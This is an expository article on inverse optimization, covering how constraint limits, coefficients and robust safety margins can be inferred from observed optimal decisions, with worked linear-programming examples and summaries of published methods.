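# Learning constraints and feasible regions from observed decisions

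## What a decision can reveal about the constraints behind it

Learning constraints from observed decisions means inferring, from the choices that a person or firm made, which other choices were impossible or forbidden. The observer assumes that the decision maker was trying to do well by some measure but was limited by something such as a capacity, a budget, a safety rule or a law of physics. Much of the theory comes from inverse optimization, a branch of operations research. In *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) describe it as the reverse of ordinary optimization, with decisions as the input and an objective, a set of constraints or both as the output. Researchers in robotics, machine learning, power engineering and constraint programming pursue the same goal with other kinds of data.

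### The forward problem

Most of these methods start from a forward problem, the optimization problem that the observer assumes the decision maker solves. The decision maker minimizes or maximizes an objective function over a feasible region, which is the set of all decisions that satisfy every constraint. When the constraints represent safety requirements, the region is also called a safe set.

In a linear program, the objective and the constraints are all linear. The weights in the objective are called the cost vector, even when the objective is a profit to maximize. Each constraint has the form a·x ≤ b, where a holds the coefficients and b is the right-hand side, or limit. With two decision variables, each constraint limits the feasible region to one side of a straight line. If this region is bounded, it is a polygon, and at least one of its corners is optimal.

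Take a workshop that makes two goods and earns 3 per unit of the first and 2 per unit of the second. Its machines can turn out at most 3 units of either good, and it has labour for 4 units in all. Its forward problem is:

maximize 3x₁ + 2x₂ subject to x₁ ≤ 3, x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The feasible region has five corners: (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 3). The workshop would earn 0, 9, 11, 9 and 6 at these corners, so it makes 3 units of the first good and 1 of the second. The first and third limits are binding at (3, 1) because they hold with equality. The second limit is slack because it allows 3 units of the second good and the workshop makes only 1.

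### Duality and shadow prices

Comparing corners proves that (3, 1) is best, but there is a shorter proof that inverse methods rely on heavily. Adding the first limit to twice the third gives x₁ + 2(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 3 + 8, or 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 11. The left-hand side is the profit, so no feasible plan earns more than 11, and (3, 1) earns exactly that. Other multipliers give true but looser bounds. For instance, three times the third limit shows only that profit cannot exceed 12.

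Finding the multipliers that give the tightest bound is itself a linear program, the dual of the original one. The original problem is to maximize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where the rows of A are the coefficients of the constraints. The dual is to minimize bᵀλ subject to Aᵀλ ≥ c and λ ≥ 0. Weak duality means that every feasible λ gives a valid bound, and strong duality means that the best bound equals the optimal value. Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Convex Optimization* that strong duality fails for linear programs only when neither problem is feasible.

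The multipliers 1, 0 and 2 are also the shadow prices of the three limits. A shadow price is how much the optimal value would change if the limit were one unit looser. With labour for 5 units, the workshop would make (3, 2) and earn 13, a gain of 2. With a first limit of 4, it would make (4, 0) and earn 12, a gain of 1. Loosening the second limit would gain nothing. These rates hold only over a range. Labour beyond 6 units adds nothing, because both goods have then reached their own limits. Boyd and Vandenberghe use weak duality to derive an inequality showing that loosening a limit by any amount never gains more than the shadow price times that amount.

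The lecture notes *Convex and Linear Optimization* give the usual economic reading, in which the shadow price of a raw material is what the firm would pay for one more unit, and only a scarce material has a price above zero. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* objects that this wording can lead to wrong decisions. If the profits of 3 and 2 are calculated after wages, the shadow price of 2 is the most the workshop should pay for extra labour on top of the ordinary wage. A manager who treated 2 as the limit on the total wage would turn down labour worth hiring.

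### The KKT conditions

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this reasoning to problems with curved objectives and constraints. In words, they require that the decision satisfy every constraint, that no shadow price be negative, and that only binding constraints have a positive shadow price. The last requirement is that the direction in which the objective improves fastest be a sum of the outward directions of the binding constraints, each weighted by its shadow price. If it were not, some small step would improve the objective without leaving the region. For the problem of minimizing f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for each i, Boyd and Vandenberghe write the conditions as follows:

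1. fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i (feasibility);
2. λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i;
3. λᵢfᵢ(x) = 0 for every i (complementary slackness);
4. ∇f₀(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ∇fᵢ(x) = 0 (stationarity).

For the workshop, the stationarity condition is (3, 2) = 1·(1, 0) + 2·(1, 1). The left side lists the profits, and the right side sums the coefficients of the two binding limits, each weighted by its shadow price.

In a convex problem, any decision that satisfies the four conditions together with some λ is optimal. The converse, that every optimal decision has such a λ, needs a further assumption. This is usually Slater's condition, which requires a feasible point that satisfies every nonlinear constraint with room to spare. These conditions don't cover problems with whole-number variables. Chan and colleagues point out that such problems have no certificate of optimality that fits conveniently into a few equations, which makes their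 inverse versions harder to solve.

### The inverse problem

The KKT conditions tie together costs, constraints, shadow prices and a decision. Someone who solves the forward problem knows the costs and constraints and looks for the decision. In the inverse problem the observer has the decision, perhaps the costs as well, and looks for what is missing. Chan and colleagues write θ for the unknown parameters and X^opt(θ) for the set of decisions that are optimal under them. Given an observed decision x̂, they define the inverse-feasible set as

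Θ^inv(x̂) = {θ : x̂ ∈ X^opt(θ)},

that is, every setting of the parameters that would make x̂ optimal. When θ consists of coefficients and limits, each θ describes a region, and the one that a method returns is the imputed region.

This set tends to be large. For example, a region containing only the point (3, 1) makes that plan optimal at any prices. A method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the candidates, and the most common rule in the classical literature is to choose the θ closest to a prior estimate. When the data are noisy, there may be no θ that makes all the decisions optimal at once. Data-driven methods then minimize a loss, a penalty that grows as the decisions fall further short of optimal under θ, instead of requiring exact optimality.

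The same mathematics can also be used for what Chan and colleagues call design. For example, a transport planner may look for road tolls that would produce the most efficient flow of traffic when each driver minimizes their own travel cost. The planner is free to set the tolls, so any tolls that work are correct. Learning constraints is instead an estimation problem. A true region already exists, so an imputed region can be wrong even if it fits every observed decision.

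Researchers inferred unknown objectives before unknown constraints. Heuberger, in *Inverse Combinatorial Optimization*, dates the field to 1992, when Burton and Toint studied how to infer the travel times of seismic waves, assuming that the waves follow shortest paths. *Calculating some inverse linear programming problems* (1996) then treated general linear programs, again by adjusting the costs. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, listed costs, right-hand sides and the constraint matrix as possible unknowns, but kept the feasible region fixed and inferred only the costs. They showed that the inverse of a linear program is also a linear program if one measures the change in costs by the sum or the maximum of the absolute changes. Dempe and Lohse (2006), in *Inverse Linear Programming*, also treated the right-hand side as unknown, and looked for a right-hand side and a cost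 vector that together bring an optimal solution as close as possible to a given point. Constraint coefficients took longer because the stationarity condition multiplies them by shadow prices, and when both are unknown the problem is nonconvex. When Chan and Kaw (2018), in *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*, studied how to infer coefficients for linear programs without special structure, they found few predecessors. Tan, Terekhov and Delong, in *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions*, later fitted whole linear programs by gradient methods.

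### Why look for constraints

Although costs are often easier to compute, constraints are worth learning mainly because they persist when prices or goals change. Suppose the workshop's profits swap, so the first good earns 2 and the second 3. Its best plan moves to (1, 3). An observer who knows the limits can work this out in advance, but one who has learned only the old weights, 3 and 2, has outdated information. Hiring more people would move the labour limit, but a change of price alone would not. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020), in *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization*, give this persistence as one motive for imputing regions. Another is that a region can be used to classify future decisions as feasible or infeasible.

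A mistaken region also distorts the inference of costs. In a linear program with a nonzero cost vector, no interior point of the region is optimal. An observer who assumes too large a region may therefore find a sensible decision in its interior and conclude that the decision maker chose badly. Chan and Kaw illustrate this with radiation therapy. Planners choose beam intensities that treat the tumour and keep the dose to neighbouring organs within a safe limit, and some leave a margin for breathing and misalignment of the patient. This margin shrinks the region, so a plan that looks needlessly cautious to an observer who ignores it may be on or close to the boundary of the planner's actual region. This is one way an observer can confuse costs with constraints.

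### Parameters, regions and predictions

An observer may want to recover the parameters (the numbers in A and b), recover the region they describe, or predict what the decision maker will do next. These aims are easy to confuse. The right parameters give the right region, and the right region and costs together give the right predictions, except when there are ties. But different parameters can describe the same region, and a wrong region or wrong costs can still give the right predictions.

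Parameters are identifiable if the data that the observer could ever collect determine them uniquely, apart from harmless relabelling or rescaling. Doubling both sides of the workshop's labour limit, to give 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 8, is harmless because the feasible region stays the same. The workshop might also have a fourth constraint, x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 8, which excludes nothing because no feasible plan brings its left-hand side above 7. Watching the workshop could never reveal this constraint, which leaves a real gap in what the observer can know, but the gap affects no decision until another limit changes.

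A model with the wrong feasible region can likewise predict well. Without the second limit, the model still correctly predicts (3, 1) as long as the second good earns a profit and the first earns more. After the profits swap, the same model predicts (0, 4), which the workshop cannot make. A long run of accurate predictions is therefore weak evidence about the region if profits or costs hardly varied during that run.

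Ties weaken predictions further. If both goods earned 1 per unit, every plan on the edge between (3, 1) and (1, 3) would earn 4, so (3, 1) would be optimal but not uniquely optimal. Buchheim and Duer (2025), in *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, ask whether one can choose the objective and the right-hand side so that at least one optimal solution falls in a target set (the optimistic scenario) or so that all optimal solutions do (the pessimistic scenario). The difficulty of answering this depends partly on the scenario. Much of inverse optimization, including the definition of Θ^inv above, requires only the optimistic version.

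### Kinds of evidence

A decision known only to be feasible is the weakest evidence. If the workshop once made (1, 2), its limits allow that plan. If the feasible region is convex, they also allow every weighted average of the plans already seen. Such data never rule out any plan, so any larger region would fit them equally well.

If (3, 1) is the best plan and the observer knows the profits, then every plan worth more than 11 must break some limit. The plan (3, 2) is worth 13, so it must be impossible, even though nobody saw the workshop try it and fail. The decision doesn't show which limit (3, 2) breaks. If (3, 1) is only known to be within 1 of the best, the observer can exclude only plans worth more than 12. Optimal decisions also tend to be more sensitive to changes in binding limits than to changes in costs. In a two-variable example from lecture slides by Amaldi, the optimum stays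 at (4/3, 4/3) when the weight on the first variable is anywhere from ½ to 2, but moves to (2/3, 8/3) when one limit rises from 2 to 3.

Sometimes the observed decisions are labeled, such as treatment plans that a clinician accepted or rejected. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) uses rejected decisions to mark areas that the feasible region must exclude. Its authors believed that earlier inverse methods had not used rejected decisions this way. Interpreting a rejection requires no assumption about costs, but a rejection alone does not show which constraint the decision broke.

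Prices can fill that gap, because a positive shadow price shows that a particular constraint is binding, and published prices in some markets include shadow prices. Chan and Kaw cite work by Birge and colleagues on electricity markets, where a bidder wants to learn how energy moves through the network and how much each line can carry. Birge and colleagues assumed partial access to both the decisions and the dual solution, which removed the products of unknowns that complicate the problem.

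In robotics and reinforcement learning, the evidence is usually a demonstration, a trajectory of states and actions produced by an expert who obeys the unknown constraints. If the expert passes up a trajectory that would have been better, that trajectory probably violates a constraint (3, 2). For example, if a skilled driver goes the long way round an empty stretch of floor, the shorter path was probably forbidden.

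An observer who can ask questions does not have to wait for informative decisions. In a membership query, the observer asks whether a complete assignment is acceptable, and in a partial query, whether an assignment to only some of the variables is. The workshop's manager would accept (1, 3) and refuse (2, 3). Those two answers give information about the second and third limits, and no decision at the original profits would have tested the second.

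How much an observer can learn by watching alone depends largely on the context, meaning the observed conditions, such as prices or demand, that change the forward problem from one decision to the next. If the workshop optimizes exactly, seeing it choose (3, 1) a hundred times at the same profits reveals no more than seeing it once, but a single decision after the profits swap reveals a new corner of the region.

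## Recovering limits when the form of the constraints is known

Suppose an observer knows what the workshop earns on each good (c) and how much of each resource each good uses (A), but not how much of each resource the workshop has (b). The forward problem is still to maximize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. The observer sees the decision x̂ and wants to find b.

If the workshop makes some of every good, the KKT conditions reduce to feasibility, nonnegative shadow prices, the dual equations Aᵀλ = c, and complementary slackness, λᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ·x̂) = 0 for every limit i. The dual equations don't involve b, so the observer can work out the possible shadow prices first. Only complementary slackness multiplies two unknowns, λᵢ and bᵢ. It requires that either the shadow price is zero or the limit equals the amount the decision uses, so finding b is largely a matter of finding which limits bind.

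### The workshop with unknown limits

When the workshop makes (3, 1) at profits of 3 and 2, the dual equations are:

λ₁ + λ₃ = 3
λ₂ + λ₃ = 2

Feasibility requires b₁ ≥ 3, b₂ ≥ 1 and b₃ ≥ 4. The second equation implies λ₃ ≤ 2, so λ₁ ≥ 1. The first limit therefore has a positive shadow price in every solution, so b₁ = 3. The other two shadow prices add up to 2, so at least one of them is positive. Either b₃ = 4 and b₂ ≥ 1, or b₂ = 1 and b₃ ≥ 4. This means that the machine or the labour stopped the workshop from making more of the second good.

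These two families of answers meet only at b₂ = 1 and b₃ = 4. Limits of b₂ = 3 and b₃ = 4 explain the decision, and so do b₂ = 1 and b₃ = 6. Their average, b₂ = 2 and b₃ = 5, does not, because the workshop could then have made (3, 2) and earned 13. The set of possible limits therefore isn't convex, so the standard methods for linear programs can't search it directly.

A second decision settles the matter. When the profits change to 2 and 3, the workshop makes (1, 3), and the new shadow prices μ satisfy:

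μ₁ + μ₃ = 2
μ₂ + μ₃ = 3

Now μ₃ is at most 2, so μ₂ is at least 1 and b₂ must be 3. That rules out b₂ = 1 as the explanation of the first decision, so b₃ must be 4. The two decisions therefore determine all three limits, assuming the workshop optimized exactly and its limits stayed the same. If someone had repaired the second machine between the two decisions, we could not infer b₂ on the earlier day from its value on the later day.

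### Limits that never bind

Every decision gives a lower bound on every limit, since the workshop can't use more of a resource than it has. Only a binding limit also gets an upper bound. If the first good always earned more than the second, the workshop would make (3, 1) every time. Even an observer who knew that labour was 4 would then learn only that b₂ is at least 1, and would have no upper bound on it.

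A quick way to check whether any fixed limits could explain a series of decisions is to set each limit to the largest amount that any of the decisions used, and see whether every decision is then optimal. If one isn't, no other limits can explain them all, because looser limits only add alternatives and tighter ones rule out a decision the workshop made. For the workshop, this gives limits of 3, 1 and 4 after the first decision and 3, 3 and 4 after both. The first set fits the first decision, but it wrongly implies that the workshop could never make (1, 3).

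To choose a less extreme answer, the classical approach picks the limits closest to a prior estimate. Chan and colleagues give a formulation that handles the either-or structure with binary variables. They state it for an unknown cost vector as well, but the observer can simply fix the costs if they are known. In the workshop's notation, each limit gets a variable zᵢ that is 0 or 1, and complementary slackness becomes:

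0 ≤ bᵢ − aᵢ·x̂ ≤ Mzᵢ and 0 ≤ λᵢ ≤ M(1 − zᵢ)

Here M is a number large enough not to exclude any plausible slack or shadow price. When zᵢ is 0, limit i binds, and when zᵢ is 1, its shadow price is zero. Measuring distance by the sum or the maximum of the absolute changes makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program. With m limits there are 2ᵐ patterns of zeros and ones, but a good solver can discard many of them without checking them individually.

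The result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose an engineer who has seen only (3, 1) starts from a guess of 4, 4 and 5 for the limits and minimizes the sum of absolute changes. The closest explanation is 3, 4 and 4, where the second limit is still the engineer's guess because the data did not change it. A guess of 4, 2 and 7 leads instead to 3, 1 and 7, which wrongly attributes a labour shortage to the machine. That model predicts (3, 1) again after the profits swap, but the workshop actually makes (1, 3).

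### Why the search can be hard

If the limits can vary independently and there is no prior, the quick check above is enough. Buchheim and Duer study limits that depend on shared parameters, as when one budget pays for both machines and labour. They prove that deciding whether any parameter values make a given decision optimal is NP-complete, even when the costs are known, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows polynomially with its size.

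The proof encodes a logical formula in the limits. An unknown number s between 0 and 1 sets two of the limits, y ≤ s and y ≤ 1 − s. The objective rewards a larger y, yet the given decision has y = 0, so one of the two limits must be zero and s must be 0 or 1. Many such numbers act as the formula's true-or-false variables, and further limits express its clauses. Finding values of these numbers that explain the decision then amounts to finding an assignment that makes the formula true.

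This is hard because the observer must find out which limits bind. Buchheim and Duer show that when the binding limits are known, the problem reduces to checking whether a system of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. They also show that it is tractable for linear programs in standard form, which consist of equations in nonnegative variables. In that form the decision includes the slack in each constraint. An observer of the workshop would see how many machine hours went unused as well as what was made, and so would not have to guess which limits were binding.

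### Capacities in flow networks

The same choice between binding limits appears in transport networks, where the unknown limits are the arc capacities. Suppose 5 units travel from a plant to a customer by a route that costs 1 per unit, and 3 more by a route that costs 2. Moving a unit to the cheaper route would save 1, so the cheaper route must be full. If it consists of two arcs in a row, at least one of them has a capacity of 5, but the flow doesn't show which. The arcs of the expensive route can carry at least 3 units and perhaps many more.

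Güler and Hamacher (2007), in *Capacity Inverse Minimum Cost Flow Problem*, start from estimated capacities and look for the smallest change that makes a given flow the cheapest one. A flow is cheapest exactly when no rerouting around a cycle saves money. They show that changing capacities can block a money-saving cycle only by setting the capacity of some arc on it equal to the flow that the arc already carries. No change in capacities can make the flow cheapest if goods are travelling around a cycle with a positive total cost, because the shipper could always save money by cancelling that flow.

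The difficulty of the problem depends on how one measures the change. Minimizing the sum of the changes is NP-hard, even when every arc has a capacity of 1. Güler and Hamacher prove this by a reduction from the feedback arc set problem, which asks for the smallest set of arcs whose removal leaves a directed graph with no cycles. The minimum sum is also hard to approximate to arbitrary accuracy. Minimizing the largest single change is much easier. A greedy algorithm finds a profitable cycle, closes the arc on it with the least spare capacity, and repeats until none remains. This takes O(nm²) time in the worst case for a network with n nodes and m arcs.

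The greedy algorithm may close more arcs than necessary, because closing an extra arc does not raise the maximum change if a larger change has already been made. Güler and Hamacher added a heuristic that tries to reopen or swap closed arcs. It found the smallest possible number of closed arcs in all 24 test graphs they had built around a known answer. On grid-like networks with known optima, it found the minimum in a third of the cases, with errors below 20 percent. It never found the minimum on transportation networks, where errors reached almost 40 percent.

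Their motivating application was radiation therapy, where the capacities stand for dose bounds and a planner wants to depart from them as little as possible. An observer who wants to know the real capacities of a network has less reason to trust the smallest change, because the true capacities may not be the ones closest to the estimate.

### Knowing only the value, or having no exact fit

An observer may know how much a firm earned without knowing what it did. Černý and Hladík (2016), in *Inverse optimization*, study a problem like this, where each right-hand side lies in a known interval and the optimal value must equal a given number. An optimal value is weaker evidence than a decision. A best profit of 11 fits the workshop's true limits of 3, 3 and 4, but it also fits limits of 1, 4 and 5, under which the best plan would be (1, 4).

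Černý and Hladík prove that, for programs with equations, deciding whether any right-hand sides in the intervals give the required value is NP-complete, even when all the coefficients and costs are known. In these programs, raising a right-hand side, such as the size of an order that a firm must fill exactly, can either help or hurt. The workshop's problem is easier because loosening a limit never lowers its profit, so its highest and lowest possible profits come from the loosest and tightest limits.

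They also describe the set of answers as a union of polytopes (regions with flat sides), one for each basis, which is a choice of the variables that may be nonzero. In an example with two unknown limits between 0 and 8, the answers for any given value form a chain of line segments. Their algorithm starts from one known answer and moves in a chosen direction until it reaches the edge of a polytope, then switches to another basis if the value can stay the same beyond that edge. This can show how far the limits could vary in that direction.

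Dempe and Lohse require the right-hand side and the cost vector to each satisfy given linear equations. There may be no allowed limits and costs that explain the decision exactly, so they look for the closest fit. This search is a bilevel program, an optimization problem with another one inside it. The decisions that can be optimal typically lie on separate faces of the region, so the set of such decisions usually isn't convex.

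Dempe and Lohse give an example in which the limits are fixed and only the costs can vary. The possible decisions lie on two edges that meet at (1, 1), and the observed decision is (0, 1). Moving from (1, 1) along either edge increases the sum of the absolute differences, so (1, 1) is the best fit. A simpler test that treated the space between the edges as available would wrongly count a move straight towards (0, 1) as an improvement. Dempe and Lohse show that this test is reliable if the distance measure is smooth at the point being tested and the matrix A satisfies a rank condition. Under these conditions, it can check in polynomial time whether a fit is locally optimal, but a better fit may exist elsewhere.

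### Power limits of price-responsive consumers

Electricity consumers whose prices change every hour produce a long series of decisions under varying conditions. Chan and Kaw note that a market operator could infer bidders' consumption bounds and use them to set prices that raise profit or reduce peak demand. But the operator doesn't know how much consumers value power, so it has to estimate costs and limits together. If consumption stops rising as the price falls, consumers may have reached a limit, or they may have no use for more power.

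Saez-Gallego and Morales (2016), in *Short-term Forecasting of Price-responsive Loads Using Inverse Optimization*, treat a pool of consumers as one decision maker that solves a linear program every hour:

maximize Σ x_b(u_b − p) subject to L ≤ Σ x_b ≤ U and 0 ≤ x_b ≤ E_b

The sums run over blocks of power, indexed by b. The pool consumes x_b from a block of size E_b, values each unit at the marginal utility u_b and pays the price p. The utilities and the power limits L and U are unknown and may vary linearly with the hour, the weather and past prices and loads. Estimating them all at once would mean multiplying unknown limits by unknown shadow prices, so Saez-Gallego and Morales split the work into two linear programs.

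The first program fits the limits without using the current price. For each limit, it penalizes the distance to loads inside the limit with weight 1 − K and the distance to loads outside it with weight K. Minimizing this penalty is a form of quantile regression. With K = 0.98, roughly 2 percent of the training loads lie above the upper limit U and another 2 percent below the lower limit L. When K is below one half, the two limits coincide, so the price cannot affect the forecast. Saez-Gallego and Morales choose K by testing forecasts on a separate week of data.

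The second program moves any load outside the limits to the nearest limit and then estimates the utilities. It minimizes the total duality gap, which measures how far the adjusted loads fall short of optimal. An earlier market-bidding model by the same two researchers with Zugno and Madsen relaxed the KKT conditions instead.

Saez-Gallego and Morales tested the procedure on 100 simulated buildings whose heat pumps each minimized their electricity bill plus a penalty for leaving a comfortable temperature range. They trained the model on three weeks of hourly data and made forecasts one hour ahead for five days, re-estimating the parameters every hour. When the comfort range was 2 °C wide, the normalized root mean square error was 0.089, compared with 0.131 for ARMAX, a standard time-series model that also used the current price. When the buildings had to hold a single temperature, the price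 had almost no effect on consumption and both models had an error of about 0.101.

This is good evidence that limits and utilities help to forecast flexible demand, at least in simulation, but much weaker evidence that the estimated limits are the real ones. Saez-Gallego and Morales scored only the forecasts and did not compare U with what the pumps could draw, although every simulated pump had a maximum power. They also deliberately accepted limits that some observed loads exceeded, if those limits improved the forecasts. U is better understood as the upper edge of usual consumption in given conditions than as a physical capacity.

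*Decision-Aware Predictions for Right-Hand Side Parameters in Linear Programs* (2026) covers a related problem in which the true limits become known later, so there is no need to infer them from decisions. The data pair each past context with the true right-hand side, and the task is to predict the next right-hand side from its context. A loss function measures the error from using the predicted limits in place of the true ones.

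## Recovering constraint coefficients from a single decision

Suppose now that the observer knows how much of each resource the workshop has (b), but not how much each good uses (A). The observer can no longer start by working out the possible shadow prices, because the dual equations, Aᵀλ = c, now multiply them by unknown coefficients.

The second good earns 2 per unit. If labour is the only binding limit on it, the hours of labour in each unit times the shadow price of an hour must equal 2. One hour at a price of 2 satisfies this, and so do two hours at a price of 1, but their average, 1.5 hours at a price of 1.5, gives 2.25. The set of answers is therefore nonconvex, as it was for unknown limits. Zero-one variables worked for complementary slackness because a product that equals zero must have a zero factor. They no longer help here because infinitely many pairs of factors have a product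 of 2.

Chan and Kaw avoid this by treating the cost vector as unknown too. Given b and one decision x̂, they look for a matrix A that makes x̂ optimal, or as nearly optimal as possible, for some nonzero cost vector. The dual equations then define the cost vector instead of having to match a given c, so the extra unknown does not make the problem harder.

### Minimizing the duality gap

Chan and Kaw write the forward problem as minimizing c·x subject to aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ, so the surplus of constraint i, the room it has to spare, is aᵢ·x̂ − bᵢ. Their first model is:

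minimize c·x̂ − b·λ
subject to A ∈ Ω, Ax̂ ≥ b, Aᵀλ = c, λ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1

The objective is the duality gap, the difference between the cost of x̂ and the lower bound given by the shadow prices. The gap is zero only if x̂ is optimal. The set Ω encodes any side conditions on the coefficients, such as known ranges, and must be convex.

Replacing c in the objective with Aᵀλ gives

duality gap = Σᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ·x̂ − bᵢ).

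Since the shadow prices are nonnegative and add up to 1, the gap is a weighted average of the surpluses. An average can't be smaller than its smallest term, so the gap is smallest when all the weight is on the constraint with the smallest surplus. For each constraint, the observer therefore finds the coefficients in Ω that minimize its surplus while x̂ still satisfies the others. With m constraints, this requires solving m convex programs, which are linear if the side conditions are linear. The observer then selects the constraint with the smallest minimized surplus and also uses its coefficients as the cost vector.

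In one of their examples, the decision is (−2, 6) and the right-hand sides are −6, −6 and −10. The side conditions put the first row between (1, 0) and (1.5, 0) and the second between (0, 2) and (0, 3). The third row has a first coefficient of at most −2 and a second between −2 and −0.5, and another condition links it to the second row. The smallest possible surpluses for the three constraints are 3, 18 and 2, so the third constraint is selected, with coefficients (−2, −2). With these coefficients as the cost vector, the decision costs −8 and the best feasible decision costs −10, a gap of 2. No coefficients in Ω would put (−2, 6) on the boundary, so no nonzero cost vector could make it exactly optimal.

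The objective depends only on the winning constraint, so the other rows can take any values the side conditions allow. Chan and Kaw report (1, 0) for the first row, but (1.5, 0) would have worked equally well.

The choice of winner also depends on how the observer scales the constraints. Halving every number in the first constraint, including its side conditions, leaves the possible regions unchanged but reduces that constraint's smallest surplus from 3 to 1.5, below the previous winner's 2. The first constraint then wins, and the cost vector becomes (0.75, 0). The observer would conclude that the decision maker was trying to lower the first variable, whereas the original version implied an attempt to raise both. The model therefore makes most sense when the surpluses share a common unit.

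### Changing prior coefficients as little as possible

The second model has no side conditions. It minimizes Σᵢ ξᵢ‖aᵢ − âᵢ‖ subject to a duality gap of zero, where the âᵢ are prior estimates of the rows and the ξᵢ are weights that the observer chooses. Since the gap is an average of nonnegative surpluses, it can be zero only if some surplus is zero. A matrix A therefore qualifies whenever x̂ satisfies every constraint and at least one binds.

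For each constraint, the observer needs the cheapest way to make it bind. Here x̂ is fixed and the coefficients vary, so aᵢ·x̂ = bᵢ describes a plane in the space of coefficients (a line if there are two). The closest point to the prior row is its projection onto that plane. With ordinary Euclidean distance this is

aᵢ = âᵢ − [(âᵢ·x̂ − bᵢ) / ‖x̂‖²] x̂,

and the row moves a distance of |âᵢ·x̂ − bᵢ| / ‖x̂‖. If x̂ satisfies all the prior constraints, the observer moves the row with the smallest weighted distance and leaves the rest alone. If x̂ violates a prior constraint, that row has to move anyway, and the smallest sufficient move already makes it bind. Chan and Kaw give a similar closed form for other norms, so this model needs no optimization software at all.

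Their example uses the same decision and right-hand sides, with equal weights and the prior rows in the table below. Here ‖x̂‖² = (−2)² + 6² = 40.

| Constraint | Prior row | Right-hand side | Surplus at (−2, 6) | Cost of adjustment | Row after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −6 | 4 | 0.63 | (1.2, −0.6) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −6 | 12 | 1.90 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| 3 | (−2, −1) | −10 | 8 | 1.26 | (−1.6, −2.2) |

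The first adjustment is the smallest, so the first row changes from (1, 0) to (1.2, −0.6) and the others keep their prior values. Substituting the decision gives 1.2 × (−2) − 0.6 × 6 = −6, so the new constraint binds. The imputed cost vector is also (1.2, −0.6).

A small change in the coefficients can greatly change the region. The prior region is a triangle with corners at (−6, −6), (8, −6) and (−6, 22). The imputed region has corners at (−8, −6), (8, −6) and (0, 10). It excludes most of the upper part of the prior triangle and admits some decisions that the prior ruled out. The observed decision, (−2, 6), lies partway along an edge of the imputed region. Every point on that edge has the same cost, so under the model (−2, 6) is no better than the edge's endpoints, (−8, −6) and (0, 10).

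The result also depends on the weights. If the observer trusts the first prior row more and gives it a weight above 2, the third row changes instead. The implied cost vector becomes (−1.6, −2.2), so the decision maker wants a larger first variable rather than a smaller one.

Chan and colleagues summarize the method as moving the nearest facet (side of the region) until it reaches the decision. This is accurate only if "nearest" means the side whose coefficients need to change least. In the example, the method moves the first side, which is at a distance of 4 from the decision, even though the third is closer, at about 3.6. An earlier method by Chan, Lee and Terekhov keeps the region fixed and infers only the costs. It measures the distance from the decision to each side, so it would set the cost vector perpendicular to the third side.

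### Zero rows and zero costs

Both models could fit the data trivially with a cost vector of zero, which makes every feasible decision optimal. They require the shadow prices to add up to 1 because setting them all to zero would produce such a vector. But the cost vector can still be zero if the winning row is zero. A zero row also removes a constraint from the region, because 0·x ≥ bᵢ is either always true or never true.

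For the first model, Chan and Kaw assume that each constraint either has a positive right-hand side or has side conditions that exclude a zero row. A positive right-hand side also excludes a zero row, because a zero row would reduce the constraint to 0 ≥ bᵢ, which is false when bᵢ is positive. For the second model, they assume that the decision, the prior rows and the right-hand sides are all nonzero. A nonzero right-hand side guarantees a nonzero projection, since a zero row can't satisfy aᵢ·x̂ = bᵢ.

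They acknowledge that this last condition is strong, since ordinary constraints such as x₁ ≥ 0 or x₁ ≥ 2x₂ have a right-hand side of zero. The condition isn't always necessary, but the method can fail without it. In their example, the decision is (2, 2), and the row that needs the smallest change is (1, 1), from the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The projection subtracts (4/8)·(2, 2) from this row, which leaves (0, 0). The constraint disappears, the cost vector is zero, and the decision remains in the interior.

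Chan and Kaw suggest slightly changing the right-hand side, the prior row or the weights. Each of these does produce a nonzero answer in the example, but the answers have little in common:

- Raising the right-hand side from 0 to 0.1 gives a constraint equivalent to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4.
- Adding a small amount to the first coefficient of the prior row gives x₁ ≥ x₂.
- Raising the weight on that row to 10 makes the first constraint move instead, to a position equivalent to x₁ + 5x₂ ≤ 12.

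Lowering the right-hand side to −0.1, or by any other amount, would reverse the first answer to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. The result therefore depends more on the direction of an arbitrary adjustment than on the data. Chan and Kaw leave a more satisfactory solution to future work.

In a second example, the decision already lies on the boundary of one constraint but violates another whose right-hand side is zero. The repair turns the violated row into a zero row. The cost vector is sensible this time, but the region loses a side and becomes unbounded. Adjusting the weights can't help, because the violated row has to change whatever its weight.

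### Inferring a safety margin

A safety margin can put a sensible decision in the interior of the assumed region. Robust optimization formalizes such margins by requiring the decision to satisfy each constraint for all coefficients in an uncertainty set. Chan and Kaw take the nominal (central) coefficients as known and infer the size of this set. They knew of only one earlier inverse method for uncertainty sets, *Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization* (2016), which puts the uncertainty in the costs and keeps the feasible region fixed.

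In the simplest version each uncertain coefficient can lie anywhere between aᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼ and aᵢⱼ + αᵢⱼ. The worst case for constraint i is then

aᵢ·x − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ|xⱼ| ≥ bᵢ.

The sum is the safety margin, which can only shrink the region, so the decision must satisfy all the nominal constraints for the method to work. As before, Chan and Kaw either minimize the smallest remaining surplus under side conditions or change prior values of α as little as possible until some constraint binds. Both approaches require solving m convex programs. The second no longer has a closed-form solution, because a projection could make some of the αᵢⱼ negative.

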